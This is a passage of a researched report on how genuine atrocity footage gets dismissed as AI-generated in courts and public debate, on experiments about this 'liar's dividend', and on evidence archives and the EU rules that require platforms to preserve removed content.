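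Wojciak and anlen also observe that proving a recording genuine is far harder than proving it fake. One impossible hand can be enough to expose a forgery, but a picture without visible flaws may still be fake. The published checks on the Kahrizak and Minab pictures therefore relied on evidence outside the file, such as walls, satellite images, burial notices and maps. Content credentials, a form of provenance data, would make the file itself more useful in such checks.

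These external checks require people who are able to watch disturbing material. When a human rights group sent the Rapid Response Force extremely graphic footage, some of its experts chose not to watch it and relied only on the tools, whose results happened to agree.

### How much harm the false claims did

The accusations spread widely. The post falsely claiming that the Minab graves were in Indonesia passed 600,000 views and 3,000 reshares. The first post disputing the New York Times photograph also passed 600,000 views, and screenshots of its analysis reached Iranians abroad through Instagram. The accusations also distressed some of the people they affected. Saeed Ismail spent hours insisting that he existed, and Kouchari stopped defending his pictures in public.

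View counts don't measure whether people believed a post. According to anlen and Alimardani, the false analysis reached a far larger audience than any correction would, but they give no figures for the corrections. Testing whether such claims weaken trust in genuine footage would require experiments. Alimardani quotes a reply to authentic footage of Iranian casualties, whose writer blamed AI, among other things, for having "made me question everything". This is one person's testimony, and the writer also mentions manipulated headlines.

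The claim that accountability suffers is an inference. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a lie about evidence only has to create "an interval of doubt", because initial disbelief has already spread through the public by the time a correction arrives. This is persuasive for decisions that governments take within days, such as whether to condemn an attack. It is less persuasive for a trial, which may begin years later and where judges can question the photographer and ask for the original file. Alimardani and Rigot name no investigation, sanction or prosecution that failed because somebody had called a real image AI. Documentation has also continued, and HRANA has compiled a 1,350-page record of the January crackdown that lists victims by name.

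AI's share of the damage is hard to isolate. The Iranian government dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication long before these tools existed. The blackout and the phone searches also prevented or destroyed recordings, a loss that fact-checking cannot repair.

The clearest example of a state benefiting from a fake is an AI-generated video shared by Iran International, an opposition broadcaster in London. The video supposedly showed political prisoners on their way to a Revolutionary Guard base to serve as human shields. Iran's judiciary exposed the fake in a formal statement, then used it to dismiss reports about the treatment of prisoners in general as enemy psychological operations. The broadcaster quietly removed the video.

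A second case is less clearly an example of real images being dismissed as AI. On 21 April President Trump posted portraits of eight Iranian women, along with a claim by Yakoby that they were about to hang, and appealed to Iran's leaders to spare them. Someone had retouched the portraits with AI, smoothing the women's skin and making the backgrounds black. Alimardani argues that making real women look artificial made their cases harder to defend. Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news", but its quoted response concerned the supposed executions, not the pictures. It said that some of the women were free and that the others faced prison at most.

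Iran's embassy in South Africa attacked the pictures. It posted eight AI-generated women in headscarves, wrote that they too would be executed the next day, and thanked ChatGPT.

The judiciary's answer was false about at least one of the women. A revolutionary court in Tehran had sentenced Bita Hemmati to death that month, together with her husband and two neighbours, in a case that relied on forced confessions broadcast on television.

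## Experiments and interviews on whether fakes weaken trust in real footage

The accusations against photographs from Iran left open whether such claims weaken trust in real footage. Researchers at Swansea University are studying that question in a project called TRUE (Trust in User-Generated Evidence), led by the law professor Yvonne McDermott Rees. They are compiling a database of trials, running psychological experiments and simulating juries, according to *Can deepfakes undermine justice?* by UKRI, the public body that funds the project. *Truth, Trust, and AI* in Just Security describes their hypothesis that fakes in the courtroom are probably a smaller danger than the ease with which people can dismiss real footage as possibly fake.

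### A mock trial with a real air strike video

On 23 September 2023 the project staged a war crimes trial at Goldsmiths, University of London. According to Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors' trust*, the judge was Sir Howard Morrison, who had sat at the ICC. Practising barristers argued both sides of the fictional case. According to 9BR Chambers' *Joshua Kern and Kirsty Sutherland appear as counsel in landmark mock trial*, a Saudi air force pilot was charged under Britain's International Criminal Court Act 2001 with intentionally directing attacks against civilians.

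The prosecution alleged that on 7 May 2018 the pilot dropped two bombs on a street in Sana'a, the capital of Yemen, in a "double-tap" strike, where a plane returns to hit the same place while people are rescuing the injured. He admitted only a single strike, on the Presidential Palace outside the city centre. He said he attacked shortly after seven in the morning, when two Houthi leaders and no civilians were there.

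The central exhibit was a genuine video of an air strike in Yemen, posted on Twitter. It seemed to show a second bomb landing as rescuers tried to free an injured person from the rubble. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, which had verified the video and helped to organise the exercise, testified as an expert. The defence asked how far a jury can rely on a video posted online when the person who filmed it is not known for certain and so cannot be questioned.

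Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht showed a recording of the trial to people acting as jurors, then transcribed and analysed their deliberations. In *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, they report that the juries generally took the footage to be authentic because they trusted the expert. The jurors mostly debated whether the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and deepfakes and manipulation were not central to their discussions. Even after accepting the expert's analysis, they hesitated to rely on the video because its maker could not testify. The paper gives neither the number of jurors nor the verdicts, so it is unclear whether this hesitation led to acquittals.

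According to 9BR Chambers, the defence in the exercise attacked the video's anonymity and did not claim that AI had made it. Jurors discussed that anonymity and had little reason to raise deepfakes themselves. The exercise suggests that jurors in 2023 did not suspect AI without prompting, but it is a weak test of what they would do if a barrister told them the video was a deepfake and called a second expert who agreed.

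A British court would try this charge before a jury, so the mock trial resembles a possible real case, though not one at the ICC. In *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence*, McDermott Rees and Hausknecht (2026) examined the mock trial alongside interviews with international judges. They found that people deciding cases wanted corroboration, cared about the source and its possible bias, and considered expert testimony crucial. Who qualifies as an expert remains unsettled.

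### What defendants have argued in real trials

The TRUE database records what kinds of user-generated evidence appear in trials, who introduces it and whether anyone alleges a deepfake. Before the database's planned publication in June 2025, Jenkins and colleagues wrote of mass atrocity proceedings that "we have not seen the liar's dividend being employed – yet".

*Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes*, by the same three researchers, gives an example that seems to contradict this. It comes from *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, a European Court of Human Rights case about the conflict in eastern Ukraine. The evidence included a photograph that a Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, had posted on his social media profile. Investigators had used it to place his unit at Pavlovka, a site of artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. Two versions of the picture existed, one with a number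 visible on a tank behind him and one without.

Russia argued that the difference pointed to manipulation. According to Just Security, Russia also said that a slight halo around Tarasov "may indicate montage" and that the whole column of tanks might be copies of a single vehicle. In fact, Tarasov had replaced his original profile picture with the version that lacked the number. In November 2022 the judges wrote that indications of "potential" fakery fell "quite significantly short" of establishing a fabrication.

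Russia's lawyers asked a court, unsuccessfully, to distrust a real picture because somebody could have faked it. They suggested montage and cloning, which do not require AI. Their attempt therefore counts as the liar's dividend unless the definition requires a claim about AI, and the project's statement is accurate only under that narrower definition.

Defendants in atrocity trials have also disputed videos on older grounds. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) describes how the defence in the ICC trial of Al Hassan, over crimes in Mali, challenged the authenticity of videos that nobody had formally authenticated. In 2024 the judges relied on them anyway. A witness had recognised some of the locations, a geolocation expert had identified the same ones, another expert had analysed the files' metadata, and other, authenticated videos showed similar scenes.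 Hausknecht has found that in domestic prosecutions of international crimes, defence lawyers dispute what a video proves about the accused much more often than whether it is real.

Jenkins and colleagues list a few attempts to challenge evidence as fake outside atrocity cases, all unsuccessful. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, suggested that the evidence against him might be a deepfake, but the jury convicted him. Tesla's lawyers argued that a recorded interview with Elon Musk might also be a deepfake.

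In January 2026 a committee that advises the US federal courts commissioned a survey of federal judges, and more than 900 replied. Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, reports that 98 per cent had never encountered a deepfake challenge in their court. Fifteen had, and only five of those thought rule changes should be considered. These judges mostly hear ordinary American cases, but they answered when convincing generators were already cheap and widely known.

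Atrocity trials may lag behind the technology. The videos in the Al Hassan case were filmed in Timbuktu in 2012 and 2013, when nobody could have generated them, so a lawyer could not have credibly called them deepfakes. Footage from El Fasher or Iran's crackdown has not yet reached trial, and defendants will be able to make that claim much more plausibly.

The database also covers only cases that get to court. If an investigator drops a video because its authenticity would take too long to defend, or a government delays sanctions while people argue about a photograph, it will not appear in any judgment. Alimardani and Rigot describe how the denials in Iran were aimed at the public in the days after an attack, not at judges.

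### What ICC judges expect

Between October 2022 and March 2025 the TRUE researchers interviewed 12 ICC judges, one of them recently retired. The court normally has 18 judges, so the sample covers most of the people who would decide these questions. The researchers identify the judges only by number.

Nine of the 12 interviewees already knew the word "deepfake". Of the other three, two learned it from paperwork the researchers sent before the interview. One of these two, Judge 9, had spent the weekend reading about the dangers. The interviewers reassured the judge that it would be rather difficult to make a very convincing deepfake of the kind of video seen in international trials, especially one that could withstand expert analysis. The point about expert analysis still holds up fairly well, since fact-checkers exposed the fakes from Sudan and Iran. But by early 2026, AI-generated scenes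 of crowds and war victims were convincing tens of millions of viewers. The interviewers' reassurance may also have made Judge 9 less worried.

The judges did not expect deepfakes to make it much easier for a party to have real evidence thrown out. Judge 7 compared the question to reasonable doubt, which is not the same as any doubt. On this view, a lawyer who claims that a video has been tampered with needs a reasonable basis, not just the assertion that it is a deepfake. The European judges had treated Russia's objections in much the same way.

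The judges were more worried about fakes getting into the record. Judge 7 called the ICC "the prime target" for manipulated material, and Judge 12 was sure the court would face some. Four judges said the court would have to exclude a deepfake. Judge 11 called the decision "simple": "If it is, I throw it out. If it's not, I keep it." The ICC has no specific rule excluding inauthentic material, though judges could find that such material has no probative value. Deciding whether a video is fake is harder, and Judge 12 feared "the risk of genuine error" when a case contains a huge number of files.

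The judges disagreed about who must prove that a video is real, and when. Judge 9 thought the party relying on the video must do so, with support from testimony in court. Judge 12 would not demand technical proof for every item. This judge thought the court should move on if the other side discusses a video without contesting its authenticity, but that judges should always be able to ask for proof once they have doubts.

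Suppose a prosecutor submits 300 clips from one city and the defence seriously disputes five. Under Judge 9's rule, the prosecutor needs supporting testimony for all 300 and may have to give up clips whose makers are dead or anonymous. Under Judge 12's rule, the prosecutor has to defend only five, but the court depends on the defence to notice any fake among the other 295. Defence teams are often short of money, and Judge 2 worried that they would lack the resources to "plough through all these videos". A defence team could also exploit Judge 12's rule by contesting all 300, though Judge 7's demand for a reasonable basis guards against that.

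ICC judges ruled on a version of this question in September 2026, in the case of Rodrigo Duterte. The former president of the Philippines faces three counts of crimes against humanity over killings in his campaign against drug users and dealers. His lead counsel, Peter Haynes, had argued the defence case in the Swansea mock trial. On 3 September Haynes asked the judges to add an "expert verification" field for open-source and user-generated items to the court's protocol for electronic evidence (Millenas, 2026, *Duterte camp asks ICC to tighten verification of digital evidence*). The judges refused to require expert reports because this could cause "needless delay" (Millenas, 2026, *ICC rejects Duterte bid on digital evidence*).

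The ruling is close to Judge 12's view. A request for expert reports on a whole class of evidence is not a claim that any particular video is fake, so it is not an example of the liar's dividend either. The trial opened on 30 November with a plea of not guilty (*Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at landmark ICC trial* (2026)), and the defence has had only a few days in court to dispute individual videos.

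The judges also disagreed about how much a single video can prove. Judge 11 thought it "dangerous" to rely on one piece of footage as direct evidence of a crime and preferred to use it to corroborate witnesses. Judge 8 expected footage to reduce the number of witnesses needed and to make denial harder. Almost all of them said it was important to know the source. Like the mock jurors, they worried more about the filmer's absence than about AI.

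Only one of the 12 wanted new rules on admissibility. Most thought the existing rules were enough if judges and lawyers got training, and they trusted lawyers not to submit material they knew was fake.

In interviews like these, judges can only say what they think they would do. Few ICC trials have depended on phone footage, and none of the 12 judges can have ruled on a deceptive video made with a 2026 generator. But judges are the right people to ask, unlike most participants in deepfake experiments.

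### Politicians who call real videos fake

The largest experiments on the liar's dividend concern political scandals. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real politician making an insensitive or embarrassing statement. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, while others read an apology or were shown no response.

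Politicians who called written reports about them misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. This was true whether they pointed to the general flood of false information or accused their opponents of smearing them. Against video, the general claim brought no more support than silence, and there were only some signs that blaming opponents helped. The researchers concluded that it may be harder to persuade people that authentic video is fake.

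Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) called this conclusion premature in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. Participants in the American experiments were already somewhat familiar with about half of the videos, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before. The video experiments also did not include an apology for comparison.

In early 2024 they therefore ran an online experiment at the University of Würzburg. They analysed answers from 182 Germans or German speakers, mostly students, who were recruited online and unlikely to know the material. Each participant watched one of two genuine clips of an American state politician with slurred speech, and was told to imagine finding it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement calling the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology.

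| Average rating | Politician A, "deepfake" | Politician A, apology | Politician B, "deepfake" | Politician B, apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.97 | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video technically manipulated (1 to 7, 4 = undecided) | 5.21 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.32 |
| Trust in the media (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.15 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

Viewers saw both politicians as better leaders when they lied, and became more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. Their trust in the media did not change significantly. Even after politician A apologized and admitted what the video showed, viewers were on average undecided about whether it had been manipulated.

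The lie raised leadership ratings by an average of 1.22 points compared with an apology. The team estimated that viewers' doubt about the video accounted for about 0.20 points, or a sixth, of that gain. Much of the rest may reflect the apology itself, which confirms that the politician was drunk and would lower anyone's rating. The lie might have raised ratings much less compared with saying nothing. The American video experiments made that comparison, so the German result contradicts theirs less than it first appears to.

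Governments and militias accused of massacres seldom apologise. They say nothing, blame somebody else or call the footage fake. For atrocities, it is therefore more useful to compare calling a video fake with staying silent than with apologising, and the evidence that it helps more than silence is weak.

Other differences make it hard to say whether denial would work better or worse in a war. The German viewers saw one short clip and had nothing to check it against, whereas a massacre may leave satellite images, burial records and dozens of other videos. But the viewers had no loyalty to either politician. People in a war usually have a side, and Just Security points out that people are more sceptical of material they do not want to see. A denial could therefore easily persuade an army's supporters but not its victims.

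All the footage in the German experiment was genuine, so better generators could affect the results only through what viewers have seen and heard about them. Viewers have seen much more synthetic media since early 2024, so a repeat of the experiment now might well find more doubt about the videos, including among viewers who read the apology.

### Ukraine on Twitter

Researchers at University College Cork analysed close to 5,000 tweets from the first seven months of 2022, around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to LBC's *Study finds 'deepfakes' from Ukraine war undermining trust in conflict footage* (2023), the researcher John Twomey said that much of the misinformation "surprisingly came from the labelling of real media as deepfakes". Some users had come to distrust any footage from the war.

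Many users also misunderstood what a deepfake is. Even the news report's examples of deepfakes include video game footage that people had passed off as the "Ghost of Kyiv", a legendary fighter pilot, although a clip from a game needs no AI. The report also mentions a real deepfake, in which Vladimir Putin appeared to announce peace.

The headline claims more than tweets can show. People who write about deepfakes are probably more suspicious than people who don't, and there was no comparison group that had never encountered a fake. A user who calls a video of a bombed street fake may also be lying to support one side. The tweets show that people were already dismissing real war footage in 2022, before today's generators existed, but not what share of viewers did so or whether fakes were the cause.

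By contrast, TRUE's own experiment with war footage found no general tendency to disbelieve a real video from the conflict in Syria. Jenkins and colleagues found that participants examined background voices, bystanders and the technical quality of the recording, much as an investigative journalist would. The two findings are compatible, because people look more carefully at a single clip when a researcher asks them to assess it than when they are scrolling through hundreds. But the clues these participants used are less reliable now that generators can produce voices and bystanders, as the AI clips of Sudanese women begging for help demonstrated.

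### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

The Cork researchers concluded that efforts to raise awareness of deepfakes may undermine trust in legitimate videos. A second TRUE experiment supports this. Researchers told participants how well they had distinguished real videos from deepfakes, hoping to correct the overconfidence that psychologists often find in this task. Participants did not become more accurate, and their confidence did not match their accuracy any better, though confidence fell slightly in one of the groups that received feedback. However, they became more inclined to suspect that the next videos were deepfakes.

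The finding fits Chesney and Citron's warning about public education. The TRUE researchers still recommend that governments invest in digital literacy, which is consistent with that warning if the lessons teach people how to check where a video came from. Telling people only that they are bad at spotting fakes seems to make them suspicious without making them better at it.

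## Evidence lockers: proposals and working archives

Mock jurors and ICC judges both wanted to know where a video came from. The platform that first hosted it can often help because it has the upload time, the account data and usually the earliest copy online. After a takedown, the company normally erases these records and the video at the end of the retention period. An evidence locker would keep them for investigators without making the video public again.

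### The proposals

In *Social Media Platforms Remove War Crimes Evidence* (September 2020), Human Rights Watch called for an independent body that would work with the platforms, preserve what they remove, sort it and decide who may see it. Investigators, human rights groups, journalists and academics could use the material, subject to human rights and privacy standards. It added that copying public posts is not enough, because only the companies can supply videos that their software removes before anyone has watched them.

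The Human Rights Center at Berkeley followed in 2021 with the report *Digital Lockers*. It described the platforms as "accidental and unstable archives for human rights content" and outlined how they could become vaults for investigators and prosecutors, as Thompson writes in *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence*.

Lockers already exist for other kinds of material, including terrorist content, images of child sexual abuse and records of antiquities trafficking. According to Majalla's *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice*, a reprint of a 2020 Foreign Affairs essay, these lockers differ in who holds the material, who submits it, whether the law requires companies to preserve it, and who may look at it.

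For a trial, the choice of who holds the material probably matters most. Alexa Koenig, who led the Berkeley center, told Thompson that some ICC judges would like to receive material directly from the company, with its metadata intact and a record of each step from the uploader to the court. But a company that keeps the material has to judge every request, and investigators depend on its goodwill. An intermediary could take over the requests and might know more about handling evidence. The company would first have to give the intermediary the material, though, and US law may forbid that for private messages, as The Gambia discovered.

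Campaigners originally wanted one archive that everybody could use. Lawyers objected that some of the material could get people killed. By 2022 Koenig favoured three separate archives: a public one for history and memory, a secure one for legal evidence, and one for social scientists who study platforms and propaganda.

### Four working archives

None of the archives in this table belongs to a platform. They hold what people copied in time or chose to send in.

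| Archive | Who puts material in | What it holds | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemonic's archives | Its researchers and the public | Over 30 million records on five countries | Everyone for a small part; courts and others on request |
| Archive Genocide | The site's administrators | Over 156,000 videos and photos from Gaza and the West Bank | Everyone |
| Eurojust's database | National judicial authorities | Over 10,000 evidence files from 17 countries | Eurojust, and other authorities on the submitter's terms |
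| The ICC's OTPLink | Anyone | Whatever senders upload | The ICC prosecutor's office |

Mnemonic, the parent body of the Syrian Archive, works on a country only when it has local partners there. Besides searching for posts itself, it invites the public to submit material, according to the human rights group Rights CoLab, and activists who expect a takedown can ask it to copy their content quickly. The Syrian Archive divides its work into five stages. If the shopkeeper's clip of the bombed market were still online, they would go roughly like this:

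1. **Collect.** A researcher finds the clip, or somebody sends in the link.
2. **Preserve.** The archive takes a screenshot of the page, downloads it with the video, and keeps the original file beside a copy in a standard format. It computes two cryptographic hashes, and an outside company supplies a time stamp.
3. **Process.** Software and staff add catalogue data. Bellingcat, whose finds the Yemeni Archive preserves, records such things as the original link, landmarks, weather, dialects, uniforms, weapons and the recording device.
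4. **Verify.** Investigators establish where and when the clip was filmed.
5. **Investigate.** The archive uses the clip in a report on the attack or in a public dataset.

The second stage guarantees that the file has not changed since the archive saved it. It can't show what happened to the clip before then, and verification is too slow to cover everything. In 2021, TIME's *Hadi Al Khatib* put the collection at more than 3.5 million videos from Syria and said the team had authenticated more than 8,000 of them, or about one in 440. An unverified clip is still useful because a prosecutor can have it checked when a case requires it.

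The archives now cover Syria, Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Iran. Their 30 million records are equivalent to over 100 years of video, according to Mnemonic's entry in the aid-spending register IATI (2026).

Rights CoLab describes all of this material as readily accessible to the public. Kayyali, who worked at Mnemonic and is the better source on this, wrote in 2022 that the organization's websites show only a small part of it and that staff carefully consider each request for the rest, even from a court or UN investigators.

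The British Foreign Office is one of Mnemonic's donors. Mnemonic's *Analyse and tag archived content on mis/disinformation, hate speech* (2026) and the entries published with it list budgets totalling about £128,000 for the work on Syria that the office funded from November 2025 to June 2026. The largest item was £32,756 for tagging disinformation and hate speech. Maintaining the servers and software was budgeted at £28,576, and collecting new records at £19,248. These figures cover only one donor and one country, so they don't show what the whole archive costs.

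The website Archive Genocide makes its whole collection public. Visitors can search footage from Gaza and the West Bank by date, place or event, download it, and follow links to the original sources. They can also flag videos that should not be there, and administrators have one queue for review and another for duplicates. Visitors can compare a clip with its source while the source is online, but after a takedown they have to trust the site. Its home page names no organisation or person behind it, so a court would not know whom to call as a witness. The word "genocide" in the site's name is also a legal conclusion, which would give a defence lawyer reason to ask what the collectors had left out. Investigators can still use the site to find leads.

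Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, set up its evidence database in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine led the EU to widen the agency's mandate. Eurojust's *Core International Crimes Evidence Database (CICED)* (2023) lists videos, witness statements, satellite images and medical documents among the possible contents. Submission is voluntary, and the authority that submits a file controls how Eurojust shares it. According to the same document, a register records who submitted each item and which event and type of crime it concerns. A Swedish prosecutor who has a video of an execution might learn from the register that a German colleague has interviewed a witness to it.

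Eurojust's database is secure, but it can't save posts from deletion because it receives files only after a national authority has taken an interest in them. Mnemonic could not submit its Syrian videos directly, since Eurojust asks private groups to go to their national authorities first. Eurojust's *Core international crimes* reports that the database held 10,000 files at the end of 2025. That is far fewer than Mnemonic's 30 million records, though each file has probably had far more scrutiny.

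The ICC's OTPLink lets victims, witnesses, organisations and governments upload files from any device with a web browser, without going through the platforms or national authorities. The ICC promises a tamper-proof record, starting at the upload, of how its staff collect and handle each item, and it uses AI to help review the material. A witness who uploaded the original file from their phone would spare the court most of the questions about copies that the Al-Werfalli videos raised.

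At its launch OTPLink accepted up to 1,000 files and nearly four gigabytes per submission, according to Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court*. That is very roughly half an hour to an hour of high-definition phone video, enough for a witness but far too little for an archive. The interface was only in English. The ICC had earlier offered a form in Dari and Pashto for Afghanistan, but few people there knew about it. Individuals can submit anonymously, but organisations need "an identifiable sender", in the words of a prosecutor's office statement quoted in Dawn's *ICC sets up portal for submission of evidence of Israeli war crimes*.

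### Problems every locker has to solve

An evidence locker needs a way to decide what counts as evidence. Koenig suggested that a company choose a place and a period and keep the graphic content its algorithms remove there for longer. For El Fasher, this would have saved many of the execution videos but missed the harmless-looking TikTok clip that helped to identify the commander Edres Kafuti. It would also have missed the Myanmar military's entertainment pages, which were not graphic. The Foreign Affairs essay proposed starting with clear cases, such as mass killings and chemical attacks, and letting human rights groups request preservation, because the governments that normally make such requests are often implicated in the crimes. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, four organisations asked platforms to keep removed content that rights groups had identified (Human Rights Watch's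 *Human Rights Groups Call on Social Media Platforms to Preserve Evidence* (2021)).

Political sympathy can also influence selection. The essay warned against archives that reflect the preferences of Western backers. Kayyali thought policymakers were more willing to act on Ukraine partly because its victims were mostly white and Christian.

People in the footage may be in danger if the wrong person sees it. The essay proposed saving footage broadly and restricting access. Mnemonic had signed the Afghanistan appeal, but a year later it opposed "indiscriminate preservation" because a hostile government might eventually gain access to the archive. This objection is strong, since access rules cannot protect protesters once a government has seized the servers. Deleting footage that has no plausible use would protect people better, but nobody knows in advance which footage will help identify a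 killer.

Court rules give archives little incentive to be careful about privacy. White (2023), in *Closing cases with open-source*, explains that ICC judges may exclude evidence that investigators obtained by violating human rights, including the right to privacy. But when the judges decide whether a violation made the evidence unreliable, they consider whether its content would have been different without the violation. A video shows the same scene whether or not its maker agreed to its use, so White thinks the judges would probably admit it. A locker would therefore need its own privacy rules.

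Some footage is illegal to possess. A film of soldiers raping a child is evidence of an atrocity and, in most countries, also an illegal image of child abuse. A locker would need explicit legal permission to hold it, which a volunteer archive cannot grant itself. Copyright is a smaller obstacle, though nobody has settled how it applies in international criminal cases. Downloading videos from platforms usually breaks their terms of use, so archives that copy posts rely partly on the companies' tolerance.

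Neither of Human Rights Watch's appeals lists defence lawyers among the users, and Eurojust accepts submissions only from judicial authorities. Prosecutors generally have to disclose relevant evidence they hold, but this doesn't help the defence get a file that prosecutors never requested from a locker. If Haisam Omar Sakhanh's victims had received the trial he claimed, the platform records that helped to convict him in Sweden might have been his best defence, and he would have needed a way to get them. White mentions one partial safeguard. The Commission for International Justice and Accountability, a private investigative group, has a policy of collecting evidence that clears suspects as well as evidence against them. An independent locker could let both sides search under the same conditions.

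Hackers and governments threaten any large store of evidence. Some groups keep their files on computers that are not connected to the internet, which protects them from hackers but makes sharing difficult. A cloud provider makes sharing easy, but it has some control over the data and must obey its own government. The US sanctions described earlier make this a practical problem for the ICC, because Microsoft and Accenture helped build OTPLink.

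A government could also attack a locker by filling it with fakes. Anyone can send files to OTPLink, and Just Security describes how a state could submit pictures altered to show one army's uniform in place of another's. The Lieber Institute's *Digitalize It* (2023) adds that such files could distort the AI tools that sort the evidence, and that their volume might distract the court. Just Security also warns that too much suspicion of submissions would produce a liar's dividend, making it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake.

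Storage costs money every year, and trials may come decades later. White found that the poorest groups keep no copies and rely on the posts staying online, while others save files on their own computers or upload them to personal YouTube accounts, where the same software may remove them again. Koenig suggested a permanent endowment from the companies and some large governments. White prefers a standing international investigative body with its own evidence locker, so that each new conflict would not require new staff, servers and fundraising.

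A common store would also help investigators spot duplicates. If three archives hold the same clip, each under the name of a different person who re-posted it, an investigator could mistake the copies for the accounts of three corroborating witnesses. Matching hashes would identify exact copies, and perceptual hashes would identify many altered ones, but only if the archives compared them. Hashes would not show who filmed the clip. Bellingcat once credited Mohammed Al-Ghali with a video of a Libyan execution site, then corrected the article when he explained that he had only re-posted it.

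### Why the platforms have not built a shared locker

By May 2022, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter had long taken part in discussions of these proposals, and TikTok was joining them. Telegram, where much of the RSF's footage would later appear, had been "very hands off", in Koenig's words.

Koenig gave several reasons for the delay. No law required the companies to collect evidence, and they had not set up their services to do so. They also faced questions about copyright, the privacy of users and the people they film, and the security risks of giving sensitive files to foreign governments or tribunals. YouTube's remark to the BBC that it is not an archive fits her account. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Mass Atrocities in the Digital Age*, which describes a joint project with Berkeley and the International Bar Association, likewise says that private companies do not want to be custodians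 of evidence of international crimes.

The companies do cooperate when they have a reason to. The hash database they share through GIFCT avoids most of the legal problems of a locker because it holds no videos or user data. Facebook came closer to a locker when it kept the Myanmar military's removed pages, but the company itself decided what to give UN investigators. A permanent locker would give companies less control over such decisions, which may partly explain their reluctance.

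Incentives probably explain more than technology does. YouTube has lost advertisers over extremist videos, but no company is known to have lost comparable business by erasing evidence. In May 2022, four members of the US Congress wrote to the heads of YouTube, TikTok, Twitter and Meta asking for an archive of war crimes evidence from Ukraine. Koenig said then that it was too soon to tell whether the war would be the tipping point.

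Human Rights Watch reported that same month that no locker existed, and there has been little sign of one since. The Blavatnik School's project began in March 2022, and its web page still listed a final report as forthcoming in late November 2026, so either the work is unfinished or nobody has updated the page. The large platforms most likely still have no shared locker. One of them could be keeping a private locker, but investigators can't request files from a locker they don't know about.

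Mnemonic has asked for two smaller steps, which might be easier to get. It wants companies to say how long they keep removed content and to give the ICC and the UN a workable tool for requesting it.

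## Laws and company rules that require removed content to be kept

Some laws and company rules require platforms to keep certain files temporarily, although platforms have not built a shared archive for evidence. A few of these requirements take effect when a company removes a post. Most take effect only when an authority asks, and by then the company may have deleted the file.

### One hour to remove, six months to keep

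*Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) lets an authority in any member state order a company to remove terrorist content across the EU within an hour of receiving the order. The regulation has applied since 7 June 2022. It covers companies outside the EU if they have a significant number of users there, but it does not cover email or private messaging.

The regulation defines terrorist content as material that incites people to commit terrorist offences, recruits for them, threatens to commit them or teaches people how to carry them out. Footage of an attack can count if it glorifies the attack and so creates a danger of more. The same footage does not count if it is published for journalism, research or raising awareness. The website Religion and Security reports that critics feared the regulation's deadline would push companies towards inaccurate automated removal. The regulation does not require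 automation, and companies that use it must add safeguards such as human oversight.

Article 6 requires the company to keep removed content for six months. It must also keep account data that would otherwise be lost with the post, which can include the uploader's identity, log-in times and IP address. Henrik Attorps used similar records from YouTube and Facebook in the Swedish case against Haisam Omar Sakhanh.

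The company keeps this material only for appeals against the removal and for the prevention, investigation and prosecution of terrorist offences, not war crimes. Some trials involve both kinds of crime. Sweden convicted Osama Krayem of a war crime and a terrorist offence over the burning of the Jordanian pilot, so the film of that killing would have met the purpose test. But the trial came ten years after the film, past the time limit.

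The preservation duty was not written for cases like those of a pilot who bombs a hospital or an RSF fighter who shoots captives, whom prosecutors would normally charge with war crimes or crimes against humanity. Companies must also ensure that preserved files are used only for the listed purposes, so a company could contest an order from a prosecutor investigating only war crimes.

An authority or court can ask the company to keep the content beyond six months only while someone is formally challenging the removal. A continuing criminal investigation is not grounds for an extension, so a prosecutor who needs more time has to secure the file by some other order before the six months end.

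The regulation's duty to keep removed content does not cover most removals. It applies when a company removes content because of an order, or through special measures taken after an authority has declared the company "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because the company received two final orders within a year. By the end of 2023, the European Commission knew of at least 349 orders from six countries, according to a Commission document on EU Monitor, a website that follows EU legislation. Facebook alone removed millions of items as terrorist propaganda in one quarter of 2020. The regulation does not cover takedowns under a platform's rules on graphic violence, such as Instagram's removal of hospital and morgue videos from Iran.

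Article 6 is less clear about a documentary clip that a company removes by mistake, because it refers to "terrorist content", which such a clip is not. But appeals would be pointless if a company could erase the disputed file, so the better reading is that the duty to keep removed content covers the clip too.

Member states must set penalties for breaking either duty. The regulation specifies an amount only for persistently missing the one-hour deadline, for which companies can be fined up to 4 per cent of their global turnover. A company that is unsure about a video therefore has a stronger reason to remove it quickly than to preserve it afterwards.

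### Preservation orders and requests

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) on electronic evidence, which has applied since 18 August 2026, created two kinds of order. A European Preservation Order requires a company to keep data that it still has, and a European Production Order requires it to hand data over. According to *EU e-Evidence*, a guide from the compliance firm Prighter, preservation lasts up to 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and companies generally have ten days to respond to an order, or eight hours in an emergency. Member states must be able to fine a company up to 2 per cent of its global turnover for disobeying.

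Swedish or German war crimes prosecutors can use these orders because they are not limited to terrorism cases. Under Article 1 of the regulation, reproduced on EU Monitor, prosecutors can send an order directly to a company's office or representative in another member state, wherever the data are stored.

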